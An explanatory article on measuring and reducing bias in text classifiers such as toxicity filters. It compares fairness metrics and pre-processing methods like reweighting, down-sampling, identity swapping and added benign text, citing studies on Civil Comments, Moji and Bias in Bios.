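# Reducing bias in text classifiers: how pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing compare

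## What is a biased text classifier, and where can the bias be reduced?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments, and recruiters can use them to identify someone's occupation from an online biography. Researchers call a classifier biased when it makes more errors, or more damaging ones, on texts connected with one social group than on other texts. Toxicity filters, for example, have flagged harmless comments because they contained the word "gay". Engineers can try to reduce such bias before, during or after training. The choice affects what data they need, how much accuracy they lose and whether they need access to the model.

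### From text to decision

A neural text classifier typically has two parts, an encoder and a classifier proper. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) calls them *h* and *c*. The encoder turns a text *x* into a vector, a long list of numbers, and *c* turns that vector into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Engineers train both parts on many correctly labelled texts. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows as the scores get further from the labels.

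A classifier's score leads to a decision only once someone chooses a threshold and what happens to texts above it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works with commercial moderation services such as those of Google, Amazon and OpenAI. A customer sends in a comment and gets back several confidence scores, one for each kind of abuse. The customer then sets the threshold and decides whether to remove a comment above it, hold it for a human moderator, add a warning label or keep it out of recommendations.

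The harm from a biased classifier depends a good deal on how its scores are used. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical model that gives high toxicity scores to any comment containing "gay". If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people can hardly discuss gay life there. If moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish each one as soon as they have read it, comments containing the word appear sooner and other comments are delayed. If they publish in batches, there may be no harm.

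*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) examines bias against African American English, a dialect that millions of people in the United States speak. Toxic-bert, a widely used model, scored text in this dialect as 1.8 times more toxic, on average, than text in Standard American English. Ghimire built an interactive tool with a movable threshold to show how applying the same cut-off to everyone leads to unequal treatment when scores differ between dialects.

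### How a word or a dialect becomes evidence

Dixon and colleagues worked with 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Roughly one comment in ten was toxic, so more than half of the comments containing the word were toxic. A model can therefore lower its training loss by raising the toxicity score of any comment that contains the word. It could lower the loss further by distinguishing insults from self-descriptions, but the data contained too few harmless examples for it to learn the distinction. The trained model gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

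Dialect bias comes partly from the labels themselves. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that markers of African American English correlated with toxic labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. The problem with the word "gay" can arise from correct labels on an unbalanced sample, but some of the dialect bias comes from annotators misjudging tweets, which more data labelled the same way would not fix.

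A model can also pick up a writer's dialect without being trained to and without an obvious marker. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets, then trained a second classifier to predict the dialect from the encoder's vectors alone. On data balanced for dialect and sentiment, the second classifier was right 64.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. When the researchers skewed the data so that dialect and sentiment were correlated, its accuracy rose to 73.5%.

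Commercial systems still had the problem in 2024, when Hartmann and colleagues audited five moderation services. One of their datasets, ToxiGen, consists largely of machine-written statements that express hatred without slurs, along with harmless statements about the same groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Perspective API, a toxicity service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, made the opposite error. Across ToxiGen, it missed 75% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones.

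### Who belongs to a group

A collection of comments has no column for each person's gender or age, as a table of loan applicants does. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, had no information about who had written the comments in their toxicity data, so they grouped the comments by content. For example, a comment belonged to the religion group if it mentioned any religion. Such groups overlap. In one of their test sets, 40% of the comments that mentioned men also mentioned women.

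"Group" can also refer to the group of the person a text describes, as when a biography is about a woman, or of the person who wrote it. A Muslim who complains online about parking fees mentions no group, and a comment that attacks Muslims was most likely written by someone who is not Muslim. A classifier could treat comments about every religion alike and still flag comments in one dialect far too often. Fairness across the groups that texts mention is therefore not evidence of fairness across the groups that authors belong to. A text's group label records which group it mentions, describes or comes from, and a fairness figure means little unless the reader knows which of these the label records.

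### Measuring bias in decisions

Suppose a website runs a toxicity classifier over 11,000 comments, of which 1,000 mention a particular group and the other 10,000 mention no identity group. The numbers are invented.

| | No identity mentioned | Group mentioned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comments | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Toxic comments | 1,000 | 300 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 800 | 255 |
| Benign comments | 9,000 | 700 |
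| Benign comments flagged | 450 | 140 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Share of all comments flagged | 12.5% | 39.5% |
| Share of flagged comments that are toxic | 64% | 65% |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic comments that the classifier correctly flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign comments that it wrongly flags. Baldini and colleagues note that missing a toxic comment can leave people feeling threatened, while wrongly flagging a benign one amounts to censorship. The classifier here labels about 92% of comments correctly, but a benign comment that mentions the group is four times as likely to be flagged as one that mentions no identity.

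Fairness has several competing definitions. In the notation below, Y is the true label (1 if the text is toxic), Ŷ is the classifier's decision (1 if it flags the text), and A is the group.

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group's comments, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | A) does not vary with A. In the example, the shares differ by 27 percentage points. The definition ignores whether a comment is actually toxic, so a perfect classifier would fail because it would flag 10% of one set and 30% of the other. A classifier that flagged 12.5% of each set at random would pass. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) gives breast cancer as a case in which equal rates for women and men would be plainly wrong. It adds that the recorded difference between groups may itself come from biased data, so one has to know how biased the data are before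 choosing the right measure.

Equal opportunity requires one error rate to be the same for every group, usually the TPR, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A). The website's classifier looks nearly fair by this measure, with a gap of 0.05, because the TPR is calculated only from toxic comments. Some toxicity papers therefore apply the name to the FPR instead, which is calculated from benign comments. For a task with many categories, such as occupations, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, calculate the TPR gap within each category, square the gaps, average them and take the square root. This gives a single figure for all the categories, but it doesn't show which occupation is responsible for the gap.

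Equalized odds requires the TPR and the FPR to be equal across groups. Baldini and colleagues report the larger of the two gaps, which here is 0.15, while other researchers report their average, which is 0.10. The measure reflects the extra false alarms, but it applies only to the threshold at which it was calculated. It also depends on the labels. If raters have marked harmless dialect as toxic and the classifier does the same, those mistakes count as true positives.

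A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often texts are actually positive. About 80% of the texts that score 0.8 should be positive, and this should hold within each group. The example contains decisions rather than scores, but a rough counterpart is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, which is almost the same in the two columns (64% and 65%). The columns differ more on comments that were not flagged, where about 2% of those without an identity mention are toxic, compared with 7% of those with one. A moderator could fairly say that a flag means the same thing in both columns, but people who mention an identity would have reason to object, because their benign comments are flagged four times as often.

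Both sides have a point, but when groups differ in how often the positive label occurs, a classifier cannot satisfy both equalized odds and calibration except in very restricted cases. Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova proved this independently, as Ferrara (2026) recounts in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. In the example, if the classifier flagged 80% of toxic comments and 5% of benign ones, whether or not they mention the group, it would flag 240 toxic and 35 benign comments that do mention it. Then 87% of those flags would be correct, against 64% for the other comments. Someone has to decide which equality matters more, and the answer may differ between a filter that deletes comments and a queue that a human reads.

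Error rates measured on small groups are noisy. Ferrara warns that audits often treat a gap between groups as exact even when it is based on few examples. With 700 benign comments, a false positive rate of 0.20 has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With 70 comments, the margin would be about 9 points, making a modest improvement impossible to distinguish from chance.

### Measuring bias in scores

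A website may change its threshold later or use scores only to sort comments, so researchers at Jigsaw proposed measures of bias that need no threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) starts from the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1.0 means that every positive text scores higher than every negative one, and random guessing would give 0.5.

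They compute three versions of it for each group, comparing the group's texts with the "background", meaning all the other texts:

- Subgroup AUC uses only the group's own positive and negative texts. A low value means that the model cannot tell toxic from benign within the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with benign comments about the group. A low value points to false positives for the group.
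- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares benign background comments with toxic comments about the group. A low value points to false negatives for the group.

Borkan and colleagues simulated several ways in which a group's scores can differ from the background.

| What happens to the group's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shift slightly upwards | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
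| Shift far upwards | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Shift far downwards | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Toxic and benign overlap within the group | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spread out more widely, without overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Subgroup AUC does not change when all of a group's scores shift by the same amount, because their order within the group stays the same. For example, on simple test sentences, an early version of Perspective's toxicity model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for the word "homosexual" but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. The model separated toxic from benign sentences containing the word almost perfectly, but in most comparisons it gave a benign sentence with the word a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it.

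BPSN AUC does not measure missed toxic comments, and BNSP AUC does not measure false alarms. All three metrics can also be excellent after a small shift in scores that still produces unequal error rates at some of the thresholds a website might use. For such cases, Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap, which compares benign comments with other benign comments and toxic comments with other toxic ones. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 as the ideal, and reaches 0.42 for the slight upward shift in the table. They caution that such a gap may be harmless in some uses.

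### Three datasets

Most studies of bias in text classifiers use some combination of the Civil Comments, Moji and Bias in Bios datasets, and "group" means something different in each.

Civil Comments, which Borkan and colleagues released with their metrics, contains 1.8 million comments from online forums, 8% of them toxic. For 450,000 of these, crowd workers also recorded which identities the comment mentions. Human readers can catch a phrase like "same-sex marriage", which a search for identity words would miss. About 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 15% of those that mention men and 14% of those that mention women, and this imbalance misleads classifiers.

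Moji is a set of tweets used to predict whether the writer is happy or sad. Each tweet also has a group label that stands for the writer's dialect. The tweets come from a corpus introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that the corpus's creators matched tweet locations with neighbourhood census figures, found words typical of each population and used those words to estimate each tweet's dialect. The sentiment label comes from emoji, which researchers then delete from the text.

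In the version that Shen and colleagues use, the 100,000 training tweets are deliberately skewed so that 40% are happy and in African American English, 40% are sad and in Standard American English, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. The 8,000 test tweets are balanced, so a classifier that has learned to treat dialect as a sign of mood does badly on them. Their base classifier, trained without bias mitigation, scored about 72% with a TPR gap of 40 percentage points.

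That gap comes partly from the design, so Moji is better for comparing methods than for estimating how biased real systems are. The dialect label is also a poor stand-in for race. The 2016 paper notes that not all African Americans speak African American English and not all its speakers are African American. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022), which uses the same data, puts "race" in quotation marks.

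For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, including professor and rapper. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which states the person's occupation, and had classifiers predict the occupation from the rest. The group label is the person's gender, which they took from the pronouns, so it has only two values.

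Their simplest classifier, which registers only which words occur, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on it would therefore see a smaller share of women than the profession has. Across occupations, the classifier tended to be worse at identifying women in jobs where they were rarer.

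De-Arteaga and colleagues also removed first names and swapped gendered words, such as "he" and "she", to create counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the identity they mention. The swap changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions, depending on the type of classifier. This test measures only the effect of the swapped words, so it misses any other differences between the biographies of men and women, such as their specialities or how they describe their work.

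### Three points of intervention

Methods for reducing bias are named for whether they act before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the training data by weighting, sampling, relabelling, editing or adding text, then trains the model as usual. In-processing changes the loss or the training procedure so that the model learns to treat groups more alike. Post-processing changes the trained model's scores, thresholds or decisions without changing the model itself, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group.

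Researchers have used in-processing more often than pre-processing or post-processing. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) counted 123 papers that used pre-processing, 212 that used in-processing and 56 that used post-processing, with some papers in more than one category. Their survey covers tabular data, so the proportions for text may differ.

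Some methods fall between the categories. One technique removes information about the group from the vectors that a trained encoder produces. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) classify it as post-processing in *fairlib*, a software library for comparing bias-reduction methods. Baldini and colleagues reserve that term for methods that work only on a model's outputs, because changing the vectors requires retraining the layers that use them.

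## How does reweighting or rebalancing the training examples work?

Reweighting changes how much each text counts in training without altering the texts or their labels. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all texts, while weighted training minimises (1/N) Σ wᵢℓᵢ, where N is the number of texts, ℓᵢ is the loss on text i and wᵢ is its weight. A text with a weight of 2 therefore has the same effect as two copies. If the training software cannot handle weights, engineers can draw texts at random, with replacement, in proportion to their weights, as Hort and colleagues explain.

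Some researchers class reweighting as in-processing because the weights act through the loss. In *fairlib*, Shen and colleagues list fixed balancing schemes under pre-processing, but they put a method that resamples each small batch during training under in-processing. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, also separate balancing fixed in advance from resampling that changes as the model learns. By that distinction, weights calculated once, before training, are pre-processing.

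### Making group and label independent

The best-known weights are those of Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, which Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, restate and test. Of N texts, let n_g belong to group g, n_y have label y, and n_gy have both. If group and label were unrelated, about n_g n_y / N texts would have both. The weight is this expected number divided by the actual one:

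w(g, y) = n_g n_y / (N n_gy)

The texts with both group g and label y then have a total weight of w(g, y) × n_gy = n_g n_y / N. As a share of all the data, that is (n_g / N) × (n_y / N), the group's share times the label's share, so group and label are independent in the weighted data. Adding these totals over the labels gives n_g, and adding them over the groups gives n_y, so each group and each label keeps its original total weight.

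Suppose the website in the earlier example trains a classifier on 11,000 comments with the same make-up, of which 1,300 are toxic and 1,000 mention the group, with 300 in both categories. If mentions and toxicity were unrelated, about 118 toxic comments would mention the group. There are actually 300, so each gets a weight of 118/300, or 0.39. Benign comments that mention the group get 1.26. Among comments that mention no identity, toxic ones get 1.18 and benign ones 0.98. In the weighted data, 11.8% of comments are toxic whether or not they mention the group, compared with 30% and 10% before. A mention by itself no longer helps a model predict the label. If the original difference was real, though, the model's scores for the group will now tend to be too low, which harms calibration.

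The weights are closer to 1 on real data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for a version of Civil Comments with about 269,000 training comments. Of the comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. The formula gives toxic comments a weight of 0.69 if they mention an identity and 1.43 if they don't. Benign comments get 1.06 if they mention an identity and 0.96 if they don't.

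### Choosing what to balance

Even when the weights make the label independent of whether a comment mentions the group, comments that mention it can count for much less in training than those that don't. In the weighted example, benign comments that mention the group have a total weight of 882, against 8,818 for other benign comments, so a model can still do well in training while wrongly flagging many benign comments that mention the group. An engineer who cares about false positives might want to give the two sets equal total weight.

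Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, propose balanced training for this kind of goal. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Averaged over one group's texts with one label, this loss roughly tracks how often the model gets those texts right. Han and colleagues therefore give each group the same total weight within the class that matters. With two groups, each text in that class gets a weight of n_y / (2n_gy), where n_y is the number of texts in the class and n_gy is the number of those that belong to the text's group. They define this weight for the class that brings an advantage, such as getting a job, and measure the TPR. On the website the advantage is having a comment left alone, so the class to balance is the benign one. Benign comments that mention the group get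 a weight of 9,700 / (2 × 700), or 6.93, and other benign comments get 9,700 / (2 × 9,000), or 0.54. Toxic comments keep a weight of 1.

With these weights, only 6% of the weighted comments that mention the group are toxic, compared with 17% of the others. A mention therefore becomes evidence that a comment is harmless, and the model may miss more of the abuse aimed at the group. Balancing the groups within the toxic class as well removes that association. The table gives the weights for several schemes, scaled to add up to 11,000 in each.

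| What the weights balance | Toxic, group mentioned | Benign, group mentioned | Toxic, no identity | Benign, no identity | Toxic share: group mentioned / no identity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% / 10% |
| Size of the groups | 5.50 | 5.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 30% / 10% |
| Size of the classes | 4.23 | 0.57 | 4.23 | 0.57 | 76% / 45% |
| Group against label (Kamiran and Calders) | 0.39 | 1.26 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 12% / 12% |
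| Groups within the benign class | 1.00 | 6.93 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 6% / 17% |
| Groups within each class | 2.17 | 6.93 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 12% / 12% |
| All four combinations | 9.17 | 3.93 | 2.75 | 0.31 | 50% / 50% |

The right scheme depends on the fairness goal. The Kamiran and Calders weights suit demographic parity because they make labels independent of group in the weighted data, so a classifier that reproduces those labels will flag the same share of each group. Balancing groups within one class suits equal opportunity, and balancing them within every class suits equalized odds. None of these schemes guarantees its goal, because the weighted loss has no term for the gap between groups. If one group's comments are harder to classify, the model can still make more errors on them.

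A training set with equal numbers of texts from each group can still produce a biased classifier. In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) built training sets of tweets with equally many positive and negative labels and equally many tweets from two groups of authors. Within one group, positive tweets outnumbered negative ones four to one, and in the other the ratio was reversed. A sentiment classifier trained on this data had a false positive rate of 47% for tweets attributed to white authors and 23% for those attributed to Black authors. For hate speech, the rates were 80% and 2%. When the researchers used equal numbers of each combination of group and label in the sentiment data, the two groups received positive predictions at similar rates.

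For a task with many categories, Han and colleagues balance the groups within every category. In *Bias in Bios*, 87% of nurses are women, according to *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*. A female nurse's biography would therefore get a weight of 0.57 and a male nurse's 3.85.

### Weighting, down-sampling and over-sampling

Engineers can also balance data by down-sampling, which discards texts from the larger sets, or by over-sampling, which draws texts from the smaller sets more often. On average, over-sampling has the same effect as weighting. Down-sampling gives the same proportions but loses the information in the discarded texts. To balance all four combinations in the website's data by down-sampling, an engineer would keep 300 comments of each kind and discard 9,800 of the 11,000.

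Han and colleagues compared weighting with down-sampling on *Bias in Bios*, using a small classifier on top of a fixed BERT encoder. BERT is a language model from 2018 that many of these studies use.

| What they balanced | Method | Training texts | Accuracy | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | – | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Gender overall | Weighting | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
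| Gender overall | Down-sampling | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Gender within each occupation | Weighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Gender within each occupation | Down-sampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Every combination of gender and occupation | Weighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| Every combination of gender and occupation | Down-sampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Balancing gender overall changed almost nothing, because the dataset already has similar numbers of men and women. When the researchers balanced gender within each occupation, down-sampling did better than weighting, even with about a seventh of the data. It did much worse when they balanced every combination of gender and occupation, which left about 90 biographies for each. They chose each model's settings to give the smallest gap while keeping accuracy above a minimum, so the table partly reflects how much accuracy they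 were willing to lose.

Down-sampling can also remove texts that a fair classifier needs. If the website balanced only its classes, it would cut the benign comments from 9,700 to 1,300, and only about 94 of those would mention the group. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues found this problem in a set of bird photographs in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024). Balancing the classes shrank an already small group and lowered the model's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately.

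### Large weights and rare groups

Weighting keeps all the data but makes the result depend heavily on a few texts. With the benign-only weights, a benign comment that mentions the group counts 13 times as much as one that mentions no identity. If an annotator mislabels an insult that mentions the group as benign, that error counts almost seven times as much as it would without weighting. The 9,700 weighted benign comments are equivalent to about 2,600 equally weighted ones by Kish's effective sample size, a standard approximation. The Kamiran and Calders weights reduce the effective sample size far less, from 11,000 comments to 10,800. If only 70 benign comments mentioned the group, the benign-only scheme would give each a weight of about 65, and the model could memorise them.

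LaBonte and colleagues saw what looks like overfitting when they trained BERT on Civil Comments with equal weight for toxic and benign comments. With weighting or over-sampling, worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and group) fell sharply as training went on, until it was no better than without balancing. They believe the model overfitted the smallest set of toxic comments, which it saw repeatedly. They trained for longer than usual, and stopping earlier appeared to prevent the collapse. On this dataset, they got better results by discarding some benign comments and then moderately over-sampling the toxic ones. Hill and colleagues later found the same collapse when they weighted or over-sampled the groups themselves, but not when they down-sampled.

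Some methods need no group labels for the training data. They give extra weight to texts that a first model gets wrong, which can include texts from neglected groups but also mislabelled texts. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports tests on Civil Comments with randomly corrupted labels. At 30% label noise, the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO, an in-processing method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, fell from 69.0% to 50.1%. The worst-group accuracy of a method that reweights texts only to retrain the model's last layer fell from 66.2% to 63.3%. Real annotation errors can be harder to handle than random ones because they may occur mainly in texts in one dialect.

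### When balanced counts are not enough

Reweighting balances the labels that annotators recorded, which may be wrong. Suppose a dataset has 100 tweets in each of two dialects, and 10 in each dialect are abusive. Annotators label all the abusive tweets as toxic, but they also label 10 harmless tweets in the first dialect as toxic. The Kamiran and Calders method then gives tweets labelled toxic a weight of 0.75 in the first dialect and 1.5 in the second. This balances the labels, but the abusive tweets now have a total weight of 7.5 in the first dialect and 15 in the second, even though both dialects contain the same amount of abuse. The mislabelled tweets also remain in the data.

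Schrouff and colleagues show that balancing can cause this kind of distortion when the label depends on the text, as it does when people read a review and rate it. They tested BERT on predicting whether Amazon customers found a review helpful, adding an artificial group marker to common words such as "the". Balancing marker and label together raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40% and cut the equalized-odds gap from 0.54 to 0.06, compared with balancing the classes alone. However, the jointly balanced model no longer made the best use of the text. Its accuracy was 57%, against 66% for the model with only the classes balanced, when each was tested on data like its own training set.

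Other features can preserve the link between group and label. For example, comments about a group may cluster under news stories that attract abuse. A model trained with weights based on group mentions can still use the words of those stories as a sign of toxicity, and may flag harmless comments there. Schrouff and colleagues reproduced this problem with handwritten digits. Balancing gave a worst-group accuracy of 84% when a coloured patch was the only misleading clue, but 56% when they added a second clue without balancing it. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) likewise found that image classifiers strengthened the associations between gender and labels even when each label occurred equally often with each gender.

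Han and colleagues found that bias also remained on Moji, a set of tweets with a deliberate link between dialect and mood. Weighting each combination of dialect and mood equally reduced the TPR gap from 31.0 to 21.5 points. In a preliminary experiment, they went past equal weighting and reduced the share of happy tweets among those in African American English from 80% to 40%. The gap fell to 11.3 points, with accuracy at 74.5%. They chose this setting based on its results on the test tweets, so the improvement could be smaller on new ones.

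The weights can also lose their effect in a large network. Once the network classifies every training text correctly and with high confidence, each loss is close to zero, so multiplying it by a large weight changes little. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks, including BERT on paraphrase recognition, with very different class weights. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but the effect faded with further passes through the data. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a mathematical account of the fading.

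Han and colleagues may have avoided this problem by keeping the encoder fixed, which leaves the model less room to memorise its training data. Hill and colleagues studied a related remedy, which is to train the whole model as usual and then retrain only its last layer on a smaller, balanced set of texts. Balancing made the full model collapse, but not the last layer, which is a simple linear classifier. Retraining helped mainly when the smaller set was better balanced than the original training data, and it requires group labels only for the smaller set.

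### Searching for better weights

Saini and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for weights that give good results, instead of calculating them from counts. The algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights, each with one weight between 0 and 2 for every combination of group and label. It trains a model with each set, scores the model's predictions and fairness, and combines and slightly alters the better sets to produce the next 20. After 50 generations, it has trained about 1,000 models. They compared the resulting trade-off curves with those from equal weights and from the Kamiran and Calders weights.

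All 11 datasets were tables, for instance of loan applicants or patients, and none contained text. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, the evolved weights were significantly better than both alternatives on 10 datasets. When the fairness goal was similar false negative rates across groups, they were significantly better on only two. With AUC in place of accuracy, they were significantly better on seven datasets for demographic parity and five for false negative rates. The Kamiran and Calders weights did not differ significantly from equal weights on either fairness goal. The comparison probably favours the evolved weights, because the search tries many weightings, while the other two methods only repeat one weighting with different random seeds and so cover less of the trade-off curve.

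Saini and colleagues suspect that demographic parity is easier to improve because a model can do so without helping anyone. In their example, a model first accepts neither of the two applicants from group A and three of the four from group B. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody from A but only one from B. The gap in acceptance rates falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and accuracy stays at 67%, but one of the newly rejected applicants from B was qualified.

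## What is gained and lost by editing, relabelling or adding text?

Reweighting can only reuse the texts already in a dataset. If few of them mention a group harmlessly, larger weights make those same few count for more in training. Other pre-processing methods change the words or the labels. The table shows what each would do to the harmless training comment "My gay neighbour fixed our fence".

| Method | Change to the training data |
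|---|---|
| Masking | The comment becomes "My IDENTITY neighbour fixed our fence" |
| Identity swapping | The data gains a copy, "My straight neighbour fixed our fence", with the same label |
| Adding benign text | The data gains other harmless texts containing "gay", for instance from an encyclopedia |
| Generating text | A language model writes new comments that mention gay people |
| Relabelling | If an annotator had marked the comment toxic, its label changes to benign |

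Researchers usually call identity swapping counterfactual data augmentation, because it adds the missing half of a counterfactual pair.

### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues found that most comments containing "gay" in their Wikipedia data were toxic, and they corrected the imbalance by adding text. They took passages containing identity terms from Wikipedia articles and assumed that the passages were harmless. Annotators checked 1,000 of them and judged 99.5% to be harmless. Collecting more harmless comments with identity terms from the discussion pages would have cost far more, because such comments are rare there.

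For each term, the researchers added enough benign passages to bring its share of toxic texts down to the share in the whole dataset. On the website in the earlier example, 30% of the comments that mention the group are toxic, against 11.8% of all comments. To match the overall share, an engineer would need about 1,540 more benign texts that mention the group. Counting each of the 700 existing ones 3.2 times would give the same balance, but it would not give the model any new examples of harmless mentions.

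Dixon and colleagues balanced short and long texts separately because toxic comments tend to be short. A model given only long harmless passages containing "gay" could still have treated the word as a sign of toxicity in short comments.

They added 4,620 passages and trained a neural network on the enlarged data. To check whether any extra text would have helped, they trained another on the original data plus the same number of random article passages. They tested the networks on about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, which they made by inserting some 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a …" and "I hate all …". For each term *t*, they took the absolute difference between its false positive rate and the overall one, then added these up, Σ|FPR − FPRₜ|. They did the same for false negatives. The sums are useful only for comparing the three networks.

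| Training data | Sum of false positive gaps | Sum of false negative gaps | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original comments | 74.1 | 36.7 | 0.960 |
| With random passages | 77.7 | 36.9 | 0.957 |
| With passages containing identity terms | 52.9 | 30.7 | 0.959 |

The chosen passages reduced the false positive gaps by 29% with almost no loss in AUC, while the random ones did not help. However, most of the gap remained, and template sentences are much simpler than most real comments. Encyclopedia articles also differ in style from online arguments, so a model may learn that a term is harmless in formal prose without learning to recognise its harmless uses in arguments.

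### One word list, three methods

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of a classifier that rates "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. They measure this kind of bias by swapping the identity term in a text *x* to get *x′* and averaging the change in score, |f(x) − f(x′)|. They then tried three ways of reducing it, all of which start from the same list of identity terms:

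- Masking replaces every term on the list with one special token, both in training and in use.
- Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments, with the original labels.
- A penalty adds λ|g(x) − g(x′)| to the loss for each comment, where *g* is the model's raw output before it becomes a probability and λ sets the penalty's strength. This is in-processing.

Masking and the penalty both worked, but augmentation helped much less. A likely reason is that augmentation trains the model only to classify each copy correctly. A model can do that and still give the "gay" version a higher score, whereas the penalty applies directly to the difference between the two scores. None of the methods reduced overall performance much, but their effects on the gaps in error rates between groups varied.

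Masking ensures that swapping one listed term for another doesn't change the model's output, because the model receives the same text either way, but it has no effect on terms the list omits. It also hides information the model may need, since "gay" can be an insult or a plain description.

### When a swap changes the right answer

Swapping identity terms assumes that both versions of a text should have the same label, but "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" is not. An engineer who copies the toxic label to the second sentence adds an error to the training data. A penalty on the difference between the two scores would push the classifier to either miss the insult or flag the harmless remark.

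Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric. They expect most of these pairs to come from toxic comments, which often depend on a stereotype or slur about a particular group, so they also tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments. This avoids many asymmetric pairs, but it doesn't prevent the model from treating attacks on different groups differently.

Another remedy is to keep only plausible swaps. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to estimate each sentence's probability and kept a swapped version only if it was at least as probable as the original. In "All Moroccans should go back to their country", the method should accept "Turks" more readily than "Germans", because people in the Netherlands more often say such things about Turks. In tests, the method was unreliable. For example, in a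 sentence about "coming out as female", it accepted the sensible replacement "gay" but also the nonsensical "young".

### Grammar, context and other languages

Translating an English word list is not enough to adapt it to another language. For Dutch, Bauer and colleagues included Moroccans, a large minority in the Netherlands, and left out Sikhs, who rarely feature in Dutch hate speech. Dutch grammar also caused problems, because the adjective "Dutch" is "Nederlands" but a Dutch person is a "Nederlander", and adjectives change their endings to fit the noun. Even a method with separate dictionaries of nouns and adjectives produced errors such as "speak Latina" instead of "speak Dutch".

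Only 2,649 posts in the dataset contained one of the 85 listed terms. From these, four methods of swapping terms, two of which used large language models, each produced between 15,000 and 49,000 new posts. After training on them, a Dutch version of BERT recognised between 81% and 84% of acceptable posts, up from 72%, but only 80% or 81% of offensive posts, down from 91%. Bauer and colleagues report that fairness improved on average, but a moderator would still have to weigh having fewer false alarms against missing more offensive posts.

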